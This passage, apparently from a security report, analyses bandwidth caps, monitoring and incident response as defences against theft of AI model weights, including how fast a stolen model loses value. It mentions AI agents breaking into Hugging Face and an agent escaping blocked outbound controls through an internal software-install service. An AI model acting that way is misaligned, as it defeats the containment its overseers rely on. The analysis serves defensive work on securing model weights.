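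A research site can adopt a stricter rule than a public service because closing its link delays some experiments and may leave expensive chips idle, but no customer loses access. Its traffic is also small enough that staff could explain most unusual peaks in advance.

### Who may pull the plug

OpenAI is trying a mix of human and automatic decisions. Its monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages someone at any hour. If the staff can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system that would stop a test if the people paged didn't answer quickly.

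Under the new rule, the on-call staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. With a cap of 1 TB a day, a thief could take about 42 GB in the hour that these two targets allow, or 1% of a 4 TB model. On an uncapped 100-gigabit link, the thief could copy the whole model 11 times in that hour. OpenAI's new speed would therefore be of little use against a theft of weights without some kind of cap.

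OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgment after it knew the details of the attack. The new rules also apply to AI agents in research and testing, and OpenAI hasn't said whether staff could close a link that carries paying customers' traffic as quickly.

Someone must have that authority before the alarm goes off. OpenAI plans to spell out who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. SANS, whose former chief of research co-wrote a post-mortem of the Hugging Face breach for security chiefs, says it covers giving every AI agent a named human owner and authorising the agent's shutdown in advance. The same arrangement would suit a capped link. If the engineer on call has to find an executive on a Friday evening and gets no answer until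 Monday morning, 2.6 TB can leave in those 63 hours.

Formal authority may not be enough. SANS suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and whether the team has practised handling two serious incidents in the same week. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in raising these questions, but they are easy to test. A developer could run unannounced drills, sending harmless dummy data across the capped link and timing how long staff take to notice and close it. The slowest results would be more useful than the average for setting the cap.

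Drills would also show what else breaks when the link closes. Staff who have never disconnected a busy service may hesitate because they don't know whether it will recover properly. Practising on one site at a time, while others serve its customers, would make a real disconnection less frightening and less disruptive.

### Faster attackers and the same cable

AI and better tools are shortening the early stages of an attack. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. In one intrusion, the attackers began taking data within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). Mandiant found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and another taking over its access fell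 from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

These figures describe criminals, who generally have less reason than spies to wait, and they come from companies that sell protection against fast attacks. The trend still looks real, and IBM (2026) infers from it that defenders have less time to detect, check and contain an attack.

A thousand agents working day and night would still need four days to send 4 TB over a link capped at 1 TB a day. SANS estimates that AI attackers are about 47 times as fast as humans at gaining extra privileges and moving between machines. If a human team needed 30 days to reach the weights, an AI team 47 times as fast would need about 15 hours. The four days of copying would then make up 86% of the operation instead of 12%, so defenders would have to do most of their detecting while the data was leaving.

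Defenders can use AI to work faster too. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it said would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to switch to an open model on its own machines. It advises others to have such a model ready before an attack. Losing a few hours this way would matter little during a 10-day transfer, but could determine whether defenders stop a one-day transfer in time.

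Fast attackers gain most by finding a link that the cap doesn't cover. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through an internal service that the tests needed to install software. OpenAI has since promised stricter limits on outbound connections, alarms for unusual volumes of data, and regular tests in which its own models look for ways out. A developer that caps outbound bandwidth would need to run such tests at least as often as it changes its network, because an AI attacker may find a forgotten route in hours.

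## How fast a slowly stolen model loses its value

A thief who copies slowly enough to escape notice may end up with a model that is no longer worth much. Rinberg and colleagues make this argument about their slowest category of theft, but they don't say how many months it takes for a model to lose its value. For a thief who wants to make money, a good estimate is the time until someone publishes an equally good model for free. In recent years that has usually taken two to six months. A thief who wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon may have longer.

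### How quickly free models catch up

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. The lag was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

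The newest estimate is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each major open-weight release, he worked out how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The shortest lag he gives is 64 days. By his dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about as well, on 4 November. A thief who started copying Fable 5.1 on its release day and took 64 days would have finished on the day anyone could download a rough equivalent.

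Raschka's method probably makes free models look slightly closer to closed ones than they are, because the closed model may have scored somewhat higher than the open one he compares it with. A matching score also doesn't guarantee that customers will switch. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but judges that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Free models therefore threaten a stolen model's commercial value more than they did in early 2025.

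### What a late copy is worth

Suppose a model's commercial value to a thief falls steadily from its release day and reaches zero when free models match it. A slow thief gets fewer days of use and also misses the earliest days, which are worth the most. If the copying starts on release day:

**share of value left = (1 − transfer time ÷ time until free models match)²**

The table applies this to a 1 TB model, using transfer times from the supporters' proposals.

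| What slows the theft | Transfer time | Value left if free models match in 64 days | In four months | In 175 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cap of 1 TB a day | 1 day | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Compressed replies and a lower cap to match | 10 days | 71% | 84% | 89% |
| The cap at a research site with 1,000 users | 28 days | 32% | 59% | 71% |
| Compressed replies, and a thief who dares use only a tenth of the traffic | 100 days | None | 3% | 18% |
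| Replay checks on replies | 200 days | None | None | None |

A stolen model still has some value after a delay of a few weeks, but it would lose about two fifths of its value in 28 days if free models take four months to catch up. Only the 200-day theft is slow enough to make the model worthless in all three cases, and that assumes the thief copies the full-size file. A thief who shrank the file to a quarter of its size would finish in 50 days and keep 35% of the value in the four-month case.

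The steady fall in value is a guess. No theft of a frontier model has been publicly confirmed, so there is no market price to check it against. A stolen model could keep some value after free ones match it, for instance if it costs less to run. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. By then, a stolen model that needs a rack of expensive chips may be a worse choice than a free one that runs on a home computer.

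Ageing matters more when it sets a deadline for a patient thief. In the example of the 4 TB model behind a cap of 1 TB a day, the alarm typically detects a complete takeover of the traffic in ten minutes, and its sensitivity follows the square law. A thief who could spread the copying over two years would succeed 11% of the time. A thief who had to finish within four months would need six times as large a share of the traffic and would almost certainly be caught. But if the thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, the four-month theft would succeed 44% of the time.

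### How fast the frontier moves

A thief who wants to compete with the developer cares more about the developer's newest model than about free ones. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability, often 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time had been around seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026).

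At the new rate, the best models can handle tasks 1.2 times as long by the end of a 30-day transfer, 3.5 times as long after 200 days, and ten times as long after a year.

The growth rate of AI models' time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculates the trend with more allowance for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

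AI may be improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If he is right about the trend, a stolen model would stay useful for ordinary work longer than the benchmark results imply.

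Release dates give another measure of the pace. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic released five Opus models between May 2025 and April 2026, an average of 82 days apart. OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 came about every 65 days. But a new release doesn't always make the previous model much less valuable. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scored 5.4 points higher than Opus 4.5, while Opus 4.7 scored only 0.9 points higher than Opus 4.6, well within the margin of error.

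### Abilities that stay dangerous

A stolen model keeps its abilities when better ones appear. If it could break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon on the day of the theft, it can still do so a year later. The theft stops adding to the danger only when the same ability is freely available or when defences have adapted to it.

Free models seem to take longer to catch up in hacking than in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate from October. In AISI's more recent *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open model did about as well on three simulated networks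 as a closed model released five months before the open model's weights. If the lag is seven months, a thief who takes four months to copy a model still has three months with hacking abilities that no free model offers.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A theft shortens that time, at least against one attacker. With a seven-month lag, a 10-day theft leaves defenders 10 days to prepare, while a 100-day theft leaves them more than three months. A cap can therefore help even when the theft succeeds, provided defenders were already preparing.

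How quickly defences adapt is much less clear. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, and his best guess is that more people and money have since gone into fixing them. But a fix doesn't help until users install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. So a stolen model has to be better than GLM 5.3 to add much to what attackers can already download.

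There is even less evidence on how quickly a stolen model loses its value for making weapons. AISI reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. In July it measured how far open models lag behind, but only in hacking, and it warns against applying the results to other abilities. If open developers deliberately leave dangerous biology out of their training data, open models could take much longer to catch up, and a stolen model would keep its advantage. If they don't, the stolen model loses its advantage only because everyone can get the same dangerous ability from open models, whose weights nobody can recall once they are published.

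Whether a stolen model becomes less dangerous as it ages depends on how danger relates to ability. In *text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg imagines protecting a series of increasingly capable models with ever tighter caps. He thinks this makes sense if danger grows with ability, but may not be worth much if every model above some level is maximally dangerous. In the second case, a model stolen over two years would be as dangerous as one stolen overnight, although the world would have had two more years to prepare.

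### Models still inside the company

These lags all start on the day a closed model becomes public. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who steals a model before its release therefore has more time before it goes out of date.

Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and free models match it four months after the release. A thief who starts copying as soon as the model is finished has seven months before free models catch up. If the copying takes 28 days, the stolen model keeps 75% of its commercial value, compared with 59% if the thief had started on release day. The three-month figure is invented, because outsiders have little evidence of how far ahead internal models are.

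The developer can also cap an internal model more tightly. At the research site with compressed replies, stealing a 1 TB model would take 280 days, longer than the seven months. But a thief who shrank the file to a quarter of its size would need only 70 days and would keep 45% of the value.

Faster AI research could make a stolen model lose its value faster or slower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). At that pace, a model stolen from Anthropic would fall behind the company's newest one sooner. But if the leading companies widen their lead over open developers, free models will take longer to match the stolen one. Training recipes that a thief developed with the stolen model could also stay useful after the model was outdated.

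### Incomplete copies

In Rinberg and colleagues' formal analysis, a theft succeeds only if the thief recovers every bit, but real thieves may settle for less. If they copy the file in order, even the first 80% won't run without modification, because every token has to pass through all the model's layers.

A careful thief could instead send a rough version of every weight first and the corrections later. If stealing a 4 TB model takes 40 days, the first quarter of the data might give the thief a crude but working copy by day 10. Stopping the theft on day 30 would then deny the thief only the final corrections. Defenders should therefore plan around the time needed to send the smallest usable copy.

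Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, which gives thieves another shortcut. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. Different tokens use different parameters, so a thief can't take just 22 billion of them. But a thief who wants the model only for hacking might be able to leave out parameters it rarely uses for that work.

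It is unknown how well this would work on a frontier model. Brown and colleagues tested small models after shrinking them, not after removing whole pieces. A rival may learn something about how the developer built the model even from a fragment that doesn't run.

### Replacing the model midway

If a developer releases a new model every 82 days, a 100-day theft will still be under way when the next model comes out. Whether the thief has to start again depends on how the developer made the new model. Pieces of the old model won't help complete a new one trained from scratch. But if the new version is the old model with some extra training, much of what the thief has copied may still be useful. If the developer stores the changes as a 100 MB adapter, copying them takes less than a minute and a half under a cap of 100 GB a day.

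The thief can also ignore the new model and finish copying the old one, if it is still there. In July 2026, AISI was still using current list prices for Opus 4.5, about eight months after its release, although at least two newer Opus models had come out. A thief who started on release day could have spent more than 200 days copying it. The stolen model would have been outdated, but as good at hacking as it was at release.

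Replacing a model is an effective defence only if the developer removes the old weights from every connected machine, including backups. That is difficult while customers still depend on the old model. For models it keeps in service, the developer could regularly reshuffle the neurons, as Greenblatt proposes, which doesn't require having a new model ready.
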